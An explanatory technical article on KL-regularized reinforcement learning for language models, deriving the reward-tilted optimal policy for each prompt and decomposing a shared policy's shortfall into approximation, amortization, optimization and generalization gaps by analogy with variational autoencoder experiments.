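# The amortization gap between one shared language-model policy and the reward-tilted optimum for each prompt

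## The separate optimum for each prompt and the one network that replaces them

A common objective for fine-tuning a language model rewards good responses and penalizes moving away from the original model. For this objective, an exact formula gives the best possible behaviour on each prompt taken by itself. Training, however, adjusts a single set of weights on many prompts at once, and the resulting network may miss this ideal on some or all of them. The amortization gap is the part of the network's distance from the ideal that arises because the same weights are used for every prompt.

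### The objective

A language model continues a text prompt $x$ with a response $y$, one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model is therefore a *policy* $\pi(y \mid x)$, a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts the policy using a reward $r(x,y)$, a number that scores the response. The score may come from a reward model (a second network fitted to human preferences) or from a checker that runs unit tests or compares the final answer with a known one.

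With expected reward as the only goal, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and cite cases from translation, summarization, story generation and code in which samples lost fluency and variety. A reward model also makes mistakes, and a policy under pressure to score well may exploit them, which is the reason that the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives for adding a penalty. The penalty charges the policy for departing from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before reward training. It measures the departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

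$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

This is the average, over samples from $p$, of how much more probable $p$ makes the sample than $q$ does, on a logarithmic scale. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the result. The full objective is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

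where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. A smaller $\beta$ allows a larger departure from the reference policy. In code, the learned reward usually arrives at the end of the response, while the trainer spreads the penalty over the tokens as differences between the two models' log-probabilities. Those differences add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, so the analysis can treat a response as a single choice.

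### The best policy for one prompt

Fix one prompt and suppose that the policy can take any shape at all on it. Writing out the KL term puts everything under one average:

$$J_x(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

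The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the denominators, taken over all responses, added up to one. They do not, so divide them by their sum $Z(x)$, the *normalizer*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting this back leaves one constant over:

$$J_x(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

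The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it vanishes only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$, the *tilted target*, is the unique best policy for this prompt, $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the value it achieves, and every other policy loses exactly $\beta$ times its KL divergence to the target. This direction of the divergence, averaged over the policy's own samples, goes by the name of reverse KL. Averaging over prompts gives the value that a policy loses overall:

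$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta \log Z(x)\big] - J(\pi) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The averaged divergence on the right, without the factor $\beta$, is the *total shortfall* of the policy.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves the identity for a single distribution, and Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write it for each prompt with its own $Z(x)$. The proof requires a reward with an upper bound and a reference policy that gives every response nonzero probability. Language models usually meet the second condition, though *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small. The odds between any two responses under the target are their odds under the reference policy times $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$, so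 a response that starts out very improbable can remain so.

Take a prompt with two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy makes equally likely. A earns reward 1, B earns 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The unnormalized weights are $0.5 \times e = 1.359$ for A and $0.5$ for B, so $Z$ is 1.859 and the target gives A a probability of 0.731 and B one of 0.269. Three policies compare as follows:

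| Policy (A, B) | Expected reward | KL to reference | Value | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, unchanged (0.5, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.120 |
| Tilted target (0.731, 0.269) | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 | 0 |
| Always A (1, 0) | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.313 |

Subtracting each value from 0.620 gives the same last column as computing the KL divergence to the target. At this $\beta$, always giving the better response is worse than no training.

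On a second prompt, the reference policy produces the rewarded response with probability 0.01. The optimal policy raises that probability to 0.027 when $\beta$ is 1 and to 0.996 when $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimum therefore differs from prompt to prompt even under the same reward rule, because it depends on the reference policy's response probabilities for each prompt.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues offer a second interpretation of the target, as a Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and then normalizes. The tilted target has the same form, with the reference policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood.

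To make this exact, their appendix introduces a yes-or-no variable, "this text is optimal", and sets the probability of a yes to $e^{r}$, with $\beta$ absorbed into the reward. A probability cannot exceed one, so they assume that rewards are never positive. If $r$ is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, for example, the posterior is the distribution of the original model's texts given that they are inoffensive. The assumption loses little generality, because subtracting a constant from every reward changes the normalizer but not the target. In the two-response case, shifting the rewards to 0 and −1 makes the probability of a yes 1 for A and 0.368 for B. With an even prior, Bayes' rule then gives A a probability of 0.731, as before.

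An exact posterior is often too expensive to compute. *Variational inference* replaces the computation with a search: choose a family of manageable distributions and look for the member with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. Korbak and colleagues show that RL with a KL penalty is such a search, over the distributions that different weights of the network produce. With $\beta$ at 1, Jensen's inequality gives

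$$\log Z \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The left side is the log-probability of the evidence, and the right side is the training objective. Statisticians call this kind of objective an evidence lower bound. The gap between the two sides is exactly the reverse KL to the posterior, by the identity in the previous section.

This reading is useful because it separates two kinds of failure. A team can specify the wrong target, because the reward does not capture what people want, or it can specify the right target and approximate it badly. Only the second failure concerns the amortization gap. The target itself is also open to doubt. Korbak and colleagues concede in a footnote that in translation or summarization one may care only about the single best output, but they answer that a full distribution still carries information about uncertainty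 and that the single most probable output is often poor. The formula also defines the target of training without explaining much about how training approaches it. Korbak and colleagues admit that their account does not explain why, in experiments by Bai and others in 2022, reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

Their paper also treats a language model as one distribution over texts, with no prompts. It notes that a parametric model may be unable to represent the posterior. But with only one posterior, the question of what happens when the same parameters must fit many posteriors cannot arise.

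### Recipes that leave the penalty out

All of this assumes that $\beta$ is above zero, but much current training sets it to zero. This is most common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a checker scores the answers. *Magistral* (2025), which describes the reasoning models of the French company Mistral, reports removing the penalty entirely because the policy diverged substantially anyway and keeping a copy of the reference model required extra computation. DAPO, a training algorithm that *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses as its baseline, also drops the penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert adds the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 to the list, along with TMax, a recipe he helped develop for agents that work in a computer terminal. The TMax team found that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe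 but lowered the reward, and the final recipe sets $\beta = 0$.

It is hard to estimate what share of training recipes drop the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, but the penalty is still in use. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it as common, for the sake of stability, fluency and less exploitation of the reward. *APO* (2025) compared training with and without the penalty in a model that handles images and text. Without it, the model did better at most steps of training on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning, but consistently worse on general benchmarks. Lambert says the penalty matters more with learned reward models than with checkers, because a policy can over-optimize a learned reward more easily. He also reports that newer recipes for tool-using models regularize against drift from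 the policy that generated the training samples, rather than from the reference policy.

Without the penalty there is no tilted target. Dymetman shows that when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other, every distribution over correct responses is optimal, and there are infinitely many. In his example three of five responses are correct, with reference probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. Always giving the first has an expected reward of 1, and so does keeping all three in their original proportions (0.20, 0.44, 0.36). The tilted target approaches the second of these distributions as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, but at $\beta = 0$ both are equally optimal. RL may still tend towards the second, since Lambert cites evidence that, among policies that solve a new task, training on a model's own samples tends to find one close to the starting point. But this tendency doesn't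 define a unique optimum, so it gives no distribution from which to measure a shortfall.

The identity holds for a fixed $\beta$ and an unscaled reward, but training with the penalty can depart from both conditions. As Dai and Du describe it, GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of responses to the same prompt. This amounts to a different effective $\beta$ for each prompt, and one that changes as the policy does, so Dymetman's statement that GRPO optimizes precisely the objective above seems too strong. According to Lambert, the first RL work on language models from human feedback adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value, so the target changed there too.

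### Paying once in training

There are two ways to obtain responses from a tilted target, which Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization solves each problem afresh. The paper's standard example is a game-playing program that searches a tree of possible moves at every turn. An amortized optimizer learns a function from problems to solutions beforehand, stores it in a network, and only evaluates it at run time. The word "amortized" comes from accounting by way of statistics. Learning the function takes a lot of computation, but each later answer takes little, so over enough answers the total is less than it would be if each problem were solved afresh.

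A commenter on the post objects that its equation for the direct case compares distributions over different variables, and suggests a plainer statement. Applied to the objective here, the contrast is

$$\text{direct: } \max_{q}\, J_x(q) \text{ for each } x, \qquad\qquad \text{amortized: } \max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

where $q$ is any distribution over responses and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network.

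Another comment under the post compares rejection sampling with RL from human feedback (RLHF). Rejection sampling draws a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward; otherwise it draws again. The responses it keeps are exact samples from the tilted target. For the first prompt above, it always keeps A, keeps B 37 percent of the time, and needs about 1.5 draws per response. For the prompt with a one-percent success rate and $\beta = 0.1$, it needs about 100 draws each time someone asks the question. RLHF does its computation in training and then answers with a single draw. The commenter omits the KL penalty from RLHF to make the comparison exact, but under the acceptance rule given here, the sampler has the same target as RLHF with the penalty.

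The network needs less compute per answer than the rejection sampler, but it is harder to change. A new reward or $\beta$ requires changing one line of the sampler, whereas the network needs further training. The sampler also solves each new prompt from scratch, even an unfamiliar one. A trained network relies on the weights it already has, and Millidge argues that the quality of its output away from the training data depends entirely on how well the learned function generalizes.

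### One set of weights

The derivation of the tilted target chose the distribution for each prompt freely. It could raise the probability of A on one prompt without touching any other. A network has no such freedom, because its weights take part in the answer to every prompt, and an update that brings the policy closer to the target on one prompt may move it away on another. Call the policy that results from one set of weights the *shared policy*, and the set of all policies that the architecture can produce by varying its trainable weights the *policy class*. Then

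$$\max_{\theta}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x(\pi_\theta)\big] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{q}\, J_x(q)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\beta \log Z(x)\big]$$

The two sides are equal if a single setting of the weights matches the target on every prompt that occurs, in which case the collection of targets is called *realizable*. Otherwise, the best setting minimizes the average reverse KL to the targets, with each prompt weighted by how often it appears. This can improve the fit on frequent prompts at the expense of rare ones.

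The inequality is a theorem, but it does not determine the size of the difference. A large transformer might match all the targets so closely that the difference is too small to notice, or it might fit many of them poorly. The training run alone does not reveal the size either. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that in large models nobody computes the exact maximizer by enumerating responses. Instead, the policy samples, receives a reward and a penalty, and updates, so the target is never available for comparison. A shortfall at the end of training may come from sharing the weights, from a limit that would apply even with a single prompt, or from an optimizer that stopped too early. Only the shortfall from sharing the weights is the amortization gap.

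## Splitting the shortfall into its parts

Researchers first separated these causes in variational autoencoders, generative models in which one network also replaces a separate optimum for every input. Their objective has the same form as that of KL-regularized RL, so the definitions carry over almost unchanged, though the measurements carry over much less well.

### An encoder in place of many separate fits

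A variational autoencoder models each data point $x$, such as an image, as generated from an unseen vector $z$. It draws $z$ from a prior $p(z)$, and a *decoder* network turns $z$ into a probability distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over images. Fitting the decoder also requires inferring which vectors could plausibly have produced a given image. This is described by the posterior $p(z \mid x) = p(x \mid z)\,p(z)/p(x)$, whose denominator is an integral over all $z$ that is intractable for a neural decoder.

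A common remedy is to approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with independent coordinates, which needs one mean and one variance per coordinate. A program could search for the best means and variances separately for each image, but *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) points out that every step of every search requires backpropagating through the decoder. Amortized inference instead uses a second network, the *encoder*, which outputs the means and variances for any image in one pass.

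For each image, the encoder's output $q$ has the score

$$\mathcal{L}[q] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\left[\log \frac{p(x,z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] = \log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x),\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

and training maximizes the average score over images. This is the evidence lower bound from the previous section, with $z$ in place of the response $y$, so it corresponds to $J_x(\pi)/\beta$. Kim and colleagues note the kinship from the other side: the encoder's gradient is a policy gradient, with the log-ratio inside the brackets as the reward.

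### The autoencoder experiments

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, asked how much of the encoder's error comes from the Gaussian family and how much from the encoder. Let $q^*$ be the best member of the family for one image. Then

$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] \;=\; \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

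The approximation gap is the KL divergence from $q^*$ to the posterior. The amortization gap is the extra divergence caused by using the encoder's output instead of $q^*$.

To find $q^*$, they ignored the encoder, started from the prior's mean and variance, and optimized them by gradient ascent for one image at a time. They stopped when ten successive checks, 100 steps apart, showed no improvement. They could not compute the true $\log p(x)$, so they used the higher of two lower bounds on it. If that bound is below the true value, the approximation gap is underestimated, but the amortization gap is unaffected because it does not depend on $\log p(x)$.

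They compared the plain Gaussian with a more flexible family that passes Gaussian samples through a flow, a series of invertible neural transformations. Fitting each image separately takes a lot of computation, so they measured the gaps on 1,000 training images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and 100 from a version of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) that keeps three bits per pixel. The gaps below are in nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The last column comes from models trained with 500 hidden units per encoder layer instead of 200.

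| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap | Total | Amortization gap, larger encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 | 2.77 | 1.11 |
| MNIST | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 | 2.85 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 | 7.28 | 3.09 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 | 52.22 | not reported |
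| CIFAR-10, 3-bit | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 | 43.72 | not reported |

On digits the two gaps are about equal. On photographs the amortization gap makes up 72 percent of the total with the Gaussian family and 96 percent with the flexible one. The larger encoder reduced the amortization gap in all four cases tested, by 17 to 47 percent. The table covers only small networks and three image datasets, so it shows that an amortization gap can make up most of the total, but not that it usually does.

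Each row also has its own decoder, and therefore its own posteriors, so comparisons between rows are confounded. Cremer and colleagues removed this problem in a further experiment on MNIST. They trained one autoencoder, discarded its encoder, froze its decoder, and trained new encoders against the fixed posteriors. They deliberately weakened the new encoders by giving them no hidden layers. With the Gaussian family, the approximation gap was 1.91 nats and the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. With a flow, they were 0.43 and 12.86 nats. The flow's richer set of distributions accounts for only about 1.5 nats of the improvement. The other 30 came from the flow's own weights, which all images share and which in effect enlarge the encoder.

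A gap is not inevitable. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shared inference function to do as well as separate fits. Simple hierarchical models meet these conditions. The paper also shows that the gap cannot be closed for some other models, including hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states produces the observations.

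### The same terms for a language model

| Variational autoencoder | KL-regularized language model |
|---|---|
| Data point $x$ | Prompt $x$ |
| Unseen vector $z$ | Response $y$ |
| Prior $p(z)$ | Reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ |
| Likelihood $p(x \mid z)$ | $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ |
| Posterior $p(z \mid x)$ | Tilted target $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ |
| Encoder | Shared policy $\pi_\theta$ |
| Best Gaussian for one data point | Policy with weights fitted to one prompt |

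The last row requires a decision. A Gaussian family exists independently of any encoder, whereas a language model has no such separate family. The natural substitute is the policy class, with the weights free to serve this prompt alone. Write $D_x(\theta)$ for the KL divergence from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ to the tilted target. Then

$$\text{approximation gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_\theta D_x(\theta)\Big], \qquad \text{amortization gap} = \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_x(\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_\theta D_x(\theta)\Big]$$

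The approximation gap uses the best weights for each prompt, while the first term of the amortization gap uses one setting of the weights for all prompts. The first term minus the approximation gap cannot be negative, because no shared setting can do better on a prompt than that prompt's own best weights. Both gaps are in nats, and multiplying each by $\beta$ gives the value lost to it.

The amortization gap can also be written without the target:

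$$\text{amortization gap} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_\theta J_x(\pi_\theta)\Big] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_x\big[J_x(\pi_\theta)\big]\right)$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both halves and cancels, as $\log p(x)$ does for autoencoders. We therefore only need to compare rewards and KL penalties, without computing the normalizer $Z(x)$.

A policy can have a small amortization gap and still perform poorly. If every weight is frozen, the policy class has only one member. Fitting each prompt separately would return that same policy, so the amortization gap is zero and the entire shortfall is approximation gap. Freeing some weights, for example by training a small adapter on top of a frozen network, never raises the approximation gap, but it may raise or lower the amortization gap. At the other extreme, a large transformer with all its weights trainable would have no approximation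 gap if it could match any single prompt's target. Whether transformers can do that depends on how hard the target is to compute, which the next section covers.

The closest measurement in RL comes from simulated robots. In *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020) studied networks that map a robot's state to the mean and variance of a Gaussian over its actions. Their objective includes an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy. At 100 random states, they ran further gradient ascent directly on the mean and variance and measured how much the objective improved. The gap was small relative to the objective and had a negligible effect on performance at evaluation. The suboptimal distributions did more harm during training, when they kept the robot from trying high-value actions. So an amortization gap can exist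 in KL-regularized RL without reducing the final reward much. However, this is weak evidence about the size of the gap in a language model, because a Gaussian over a few joint movements is far simpler than a distribution over texts.

### Unfinished training

Cremer and colleagues evaluated the encoder as training had left it. If a longer run would have improved it, their amortization gap includes the missing improvement. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, separate the two. They use an encoder in statistical models of how patients respond to drugs, where each patient has unseen parameters of their own, and they split the total into a gap due to the Gaussian family, a gap between separate fits and the best output the encoder can achieve, and a gap between that best output and the current one. For a language model with final weights $\hat\theta$, the last of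 these becomes

$$\text{optimization gap} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_x(\hat\theta)\big] - \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_x(\theta)\big]$$

The three gaps add up to the total shortfall on the training prompts.

The optimization gap can be above zero even when the training curve is flat. Rohleff and Schropp observe that in overparameterized networks the gradient with respect to the weights can vanish while the output distributions still have room to improve. Such a stall could mean that no nearby weights do better on all inputs together, or that much better weights exist elsewhere.

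RL on language models can also stop short because of how it estimates gradients. An autoencoder with a Gaussian family can differentiate through the decoder, and the gradient shows which way the encoder should move $z$. Kim and colleagues contrast this with the policy-gradient estimator, which treats the score as a black box and has much higher variance. Language-model RL normally uses the policy-gradient estimator because tokens are discrete. A response with a probability of 0.001 appears in a batch of 64 samples about 6 percent of the time, and a batch without it provides no information about its reward. If the response scores well, the tilted target may give it a large share of the probability, yet training may never find it. That loss is part of the optimization gap, even though closing it could take far more compute.

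### Prompts that training did not include

The definitions so far concern the prompts in the training set, but a deployed model mostly receives others. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, studied the corresponding problem in autoencoders, where an encoder can fit the posteriors of its training images and still do badly on new ones. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data), and its score on test images got worse as training went on. To find out whether the decoder or the encoder was responsible, they froze the decoder at each stage and refitted the encoder on the test images. The test score then stayed nearly level, so most of the overfitting was in the encoder.

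Their definition compares the trained encoder with the best member of the family on new data, and assumes that on the training data the encoder already matches that best member. A language model may not satisfy the assumption. It is safer to compute the excess over the single-prompt fits on both sets and take the difference:

$$\text{generalization gap} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new } x}\Big[D_x(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta D_x(\theta)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{training } x}\Big[D_x(\hat\theta) - \min_\theta D_x(\theta)\Big]$$

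On new prompts, the total shortfall is the approximation gap on those prompts, plus the amortization and optimization gaps from training, plus the generalization gap, which can be negative if the new prompts are easier than the training prompts.

A larger network can reduce the amortization gap but increase the generalization gap. On Fashion-MNIST, Cremer and colleagues compared an autoencoder that had a larger encoder with one that had a flow. The two had about the same estimated $\log p(x)$ on held-out images, but the larger encoder's own approximations on those images were much worse because it had overfitted. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity to protect both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting, even though this worsens the fit in training. It is unclear how far this applies to language models, because an RL run that passes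 over its prompts a few times has much less opportunity to memorize them than an encoder trained on the same images a thousand times.

### Errors in the reward

A wrong reward gives a wrong target, as the previous section noted, but that error isn't part of any of these gaps, which measure only the distance to the target the trainer set.

In the two-response prompt from the previous section, suppose people actually prefer B and would swap the two responses' scores. An untrained policy that chooses evenly has a shortfall of 0.120 nats and an expected true reward of 0.5. Training it to match the target, which gives A a probability of 0.731, would remove the shortfall but lower the expected true reward to 0.269.

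Marino and colleagues had a similar problem. They measured their gaps against a learned estimate of each action's value, which they warn may be biased. Their more accurate optimizer exploited the errors in this estimate, so it overestimated values even more until they penalized uncertain estimates more heavily.

### Where the analogy strains

An autoencoder's decoder trains alongside the encoder, so the posteriors shift to suit the approximation. Cremer and colleagues observed this in MNIST models. The best Gaussian for an image fell 1.43 nats short of the estimated $\log p(x)$ after training with the Gaussian family, but 24.6 nats short after training with the flexible family, because the decoder had learned posteriors that no such Gaussian fits. Without a warm-up phase that gradually introduces the entropy term, the shortfall for the flexible family dropped from 24.6 to 2.7 nats. Bigger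 decoders accommodated the Gaussian better, with an approximation gap of 3.90 nats for a decoder with no hidden layers and 1.63 for one with four.

With a fixed reference policy, reward and $\beta$, the tilted target stays fixed even if the architecture fits it poorly. The approximation gaps in the table of autoencoder results therefore probably understate those in RL, and the relative shares of the two gaps may differ. The experiment with a frozen decoder is a better guide. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy partway through training would bring back some of the accommodation, because the new target would be a tilted version of a policy the network already represents.

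The comparison is also strained because the policy is itself the distribution. An encoder for a 50-dimensional Gaussian outputs 100 numbers, which the experimenter can optimize without the encoder. A language model's weights produce the token probabilities directly, with no short list of parameters in between, so a separate fit means training a copy of the network on one prompt. The flow experiments are a partial precedent, because there the separate fit for an image included the neural networks inside the flow. They also show that a change of architecture affects both gaps together, and no experiment on a language model can enlarge the family while holding the encoder constant. The practical stakes differ too, because anyone who only wants to know how well an autoencoder models its data can bypass the encoder and use a slower method of inference, whereas the language model's policy is what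 people use.

Weights are also shared within a single response. The tilted target implies its own next-token distribution after every prefix, meaning the prompt plus the tokens so far. The divergence splits accordingly:

$$D_x(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}),\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. One set of weights has to produce all these next-token distributions, even when there is only one prompt.

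In a simple example, the response to a prompt consists of two tokens, each either a or b. The reference policy makes all four responses equally likely, the reward is 1 if the tokens match and 0 if they differ, and $\beta$ is 1. The target chooses the first token evenly and then repeats it with probability 0.731. A deliberately crude policy class must use the same distribution for the second token whatever the first one was, so it can match the target's distribution after a or after b, but not both. The best policy in this class chooses both tokens evenly, which makes it identical to the reference policy, and its shortfall is 0.120 nats. A transformer doesn't have this restriction because it can condition on the prefix, but it still has to use the same weights to produce next-token distributions for thousands of prefixes in a long answer.

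The definitions above compare the shared policy with separate fits for each prompt, so this loss is part of the approximation gap, because it remains even when the weights are fitted to a single prompt. If the definitions used separate fits for each prefix instead, the loss would be part of the amortization gap. Marino and colleagues in effect use prefixes, since they optimize at one state at a time and a language model's state is its prefix. Under that definition, a language model has essentially no approximation gap, because an output layer fitted to a single prefix can produce almost any next-token distribution. A reported amortization gap is therefore ambiguous unless the report states whether the separate fits were for prompts or for prefixes.

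### Assigning an observed shortfall

The following steps split a measured shortfall into its parts. They require an estimate of the KL divergence to the target, and a later section describes how to get one.

1. Fix the target by writing down the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$ as the trainer applied them. If people dislike the responses even where the policy is close to this target, look at the reward.
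2. Estimate the shortfall on a sample of training prompts and on a sample of new ones.
3. For each sampled prompt, train a copy of the network on that prompt alone until the objective stops rising. Try starting from both the trained policy and the reference policy, and keep the better result. The shortfall that remains is the approximation gap.
4. Continue training the shared network on all the training prompts, with more samples per prompt and, if the budget allows, from several starting points. The reduction in the training shortfall is the optimization gap.
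5. Subtract the approximation and optimization gaps from the original training shortfall. The remainder is the amortization gap.
6. Compute the excess over the single-prompt fits for the new prompts and for the training prompts. The difference is the generalization gap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shortfall is 0.40 nats on training prompts and 0.55 on new ones. Further shared training lowers the 0.40 to 0.30, and single-prompt training lowers both shortfalls to 0.05. The approximation gap is then the 0.05 that remains after single-prompt training, the optimization gap is the 0.10 that further shared training removes, the amortization gap is the 0.25 difference between 0.30 and 0.05, and the generalization gap is the 0.15 difference between new and training prompts. The four gaps add up to the 0.55 shortfall on new prompts.

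Steps 3 and 4 both rely on training runs that may end too early. If the single-prompt runs fall short of their optimum, the estimated approximation gap will be too large and the estimated amortization gap too small. If the shared run falls short, the estimated amortization gap will be too large, because it will include some of the optimization gap. The second error is more likely in a large model, because training one network well on every prompt takes far more compute than fitting a few copies to one prompt each.

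## Checking whether a transformer can represent the target

The approximation gap is zero if, for each prompt, some setting of the weights produces the tilted target exactly. The target's formula gives the probability of a whole response, but a transformer outputs one next-token distribution at a time, so the two are easier to compare once the target is also written as next-token distributions.

### The target one token at a time

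Take all the responses that begin with a certain prefix and add up their target probabilities. The sum is the reference probability of the prefix, times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference policy's continuations, divided by $Z(x)$. The *soft value* of the prefix is this average converted back to the scale of the reward:

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})}\Big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\Big]$$

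When $\beta$ is large, the soft value is close to the average reward of the continuations. As $\beta$ shrinks, it approaches the highest reward that any continuation can reach. Dividing the target probability of the prefix with one more token by that of the prefix without it gives the next-token distribution:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \exp\!\left(\frac{V(x, y_{\leq t}) - V(x, y_{<t})}{\beta}\right)$$

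where $y_{\leq t}$ includes token $t$. The target therefore raises the probability of tokens that increase the soft value and lowers the probability of tokens that decrease it.

The soft value of a finished response is its reward, and the soft value of an empty one is $\beta \log Z(x)$. In between, each value follows from the values one token later:

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \beta \log \sum_{s} \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{V(x,\, y_{<t}\, s)/\beta}$$

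where $s$ runs over the vocabulary. Using this recursion directly means visiting every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about $10^{94}$ of them.

Suppose a response consists of two words. The reference policy starts with "green" or "black" with equal probability. After "green" it writes "tea" with probability 0.9 and "coffee" with probability 0.1; after "black" the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The reward is 1 if the last word is "tea" and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is 1.

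| Prefix | Soft value | Next word | Reference probability | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0.665 | green | 0.500 | 0.655 |
| green | 0.935 | tea | 0.900 | 0.961 |
| black | 0.295 | tea | 0.200 | 0.405 |

The reward depends only on the last word, but the target also changes the probabilities for the first word, because "green" usually leads to "tea". As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability of "green" rises toward 0.818. A policy that tilted the second word correctly but left the probability of "green" at 0.5 would have a shortfall of 0.050 nats when $\beta$ is 1.

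Longer texts need the same look-ahead over more steps. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) consider a language model that must never write the word "malaria". The ideal distribution excludes the word and also lowers the probability of openings such as "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of", since they tend to lead to it. Blocking the word only at the moment it would appear therefore doesn't give the right distribution.

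### A harder function than the reward

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2026) argues that a policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to be unable to represent its target. A reward model only has to score finished responses, but a policy has to account for the soft value of every prefix, which depends on both the reward and the probabilities the reference policy gives to possible continuations. The paper's argument is about direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to preference data without a separate reward model, but it should also apply to RL with a KL penalty, which has the same optimum.

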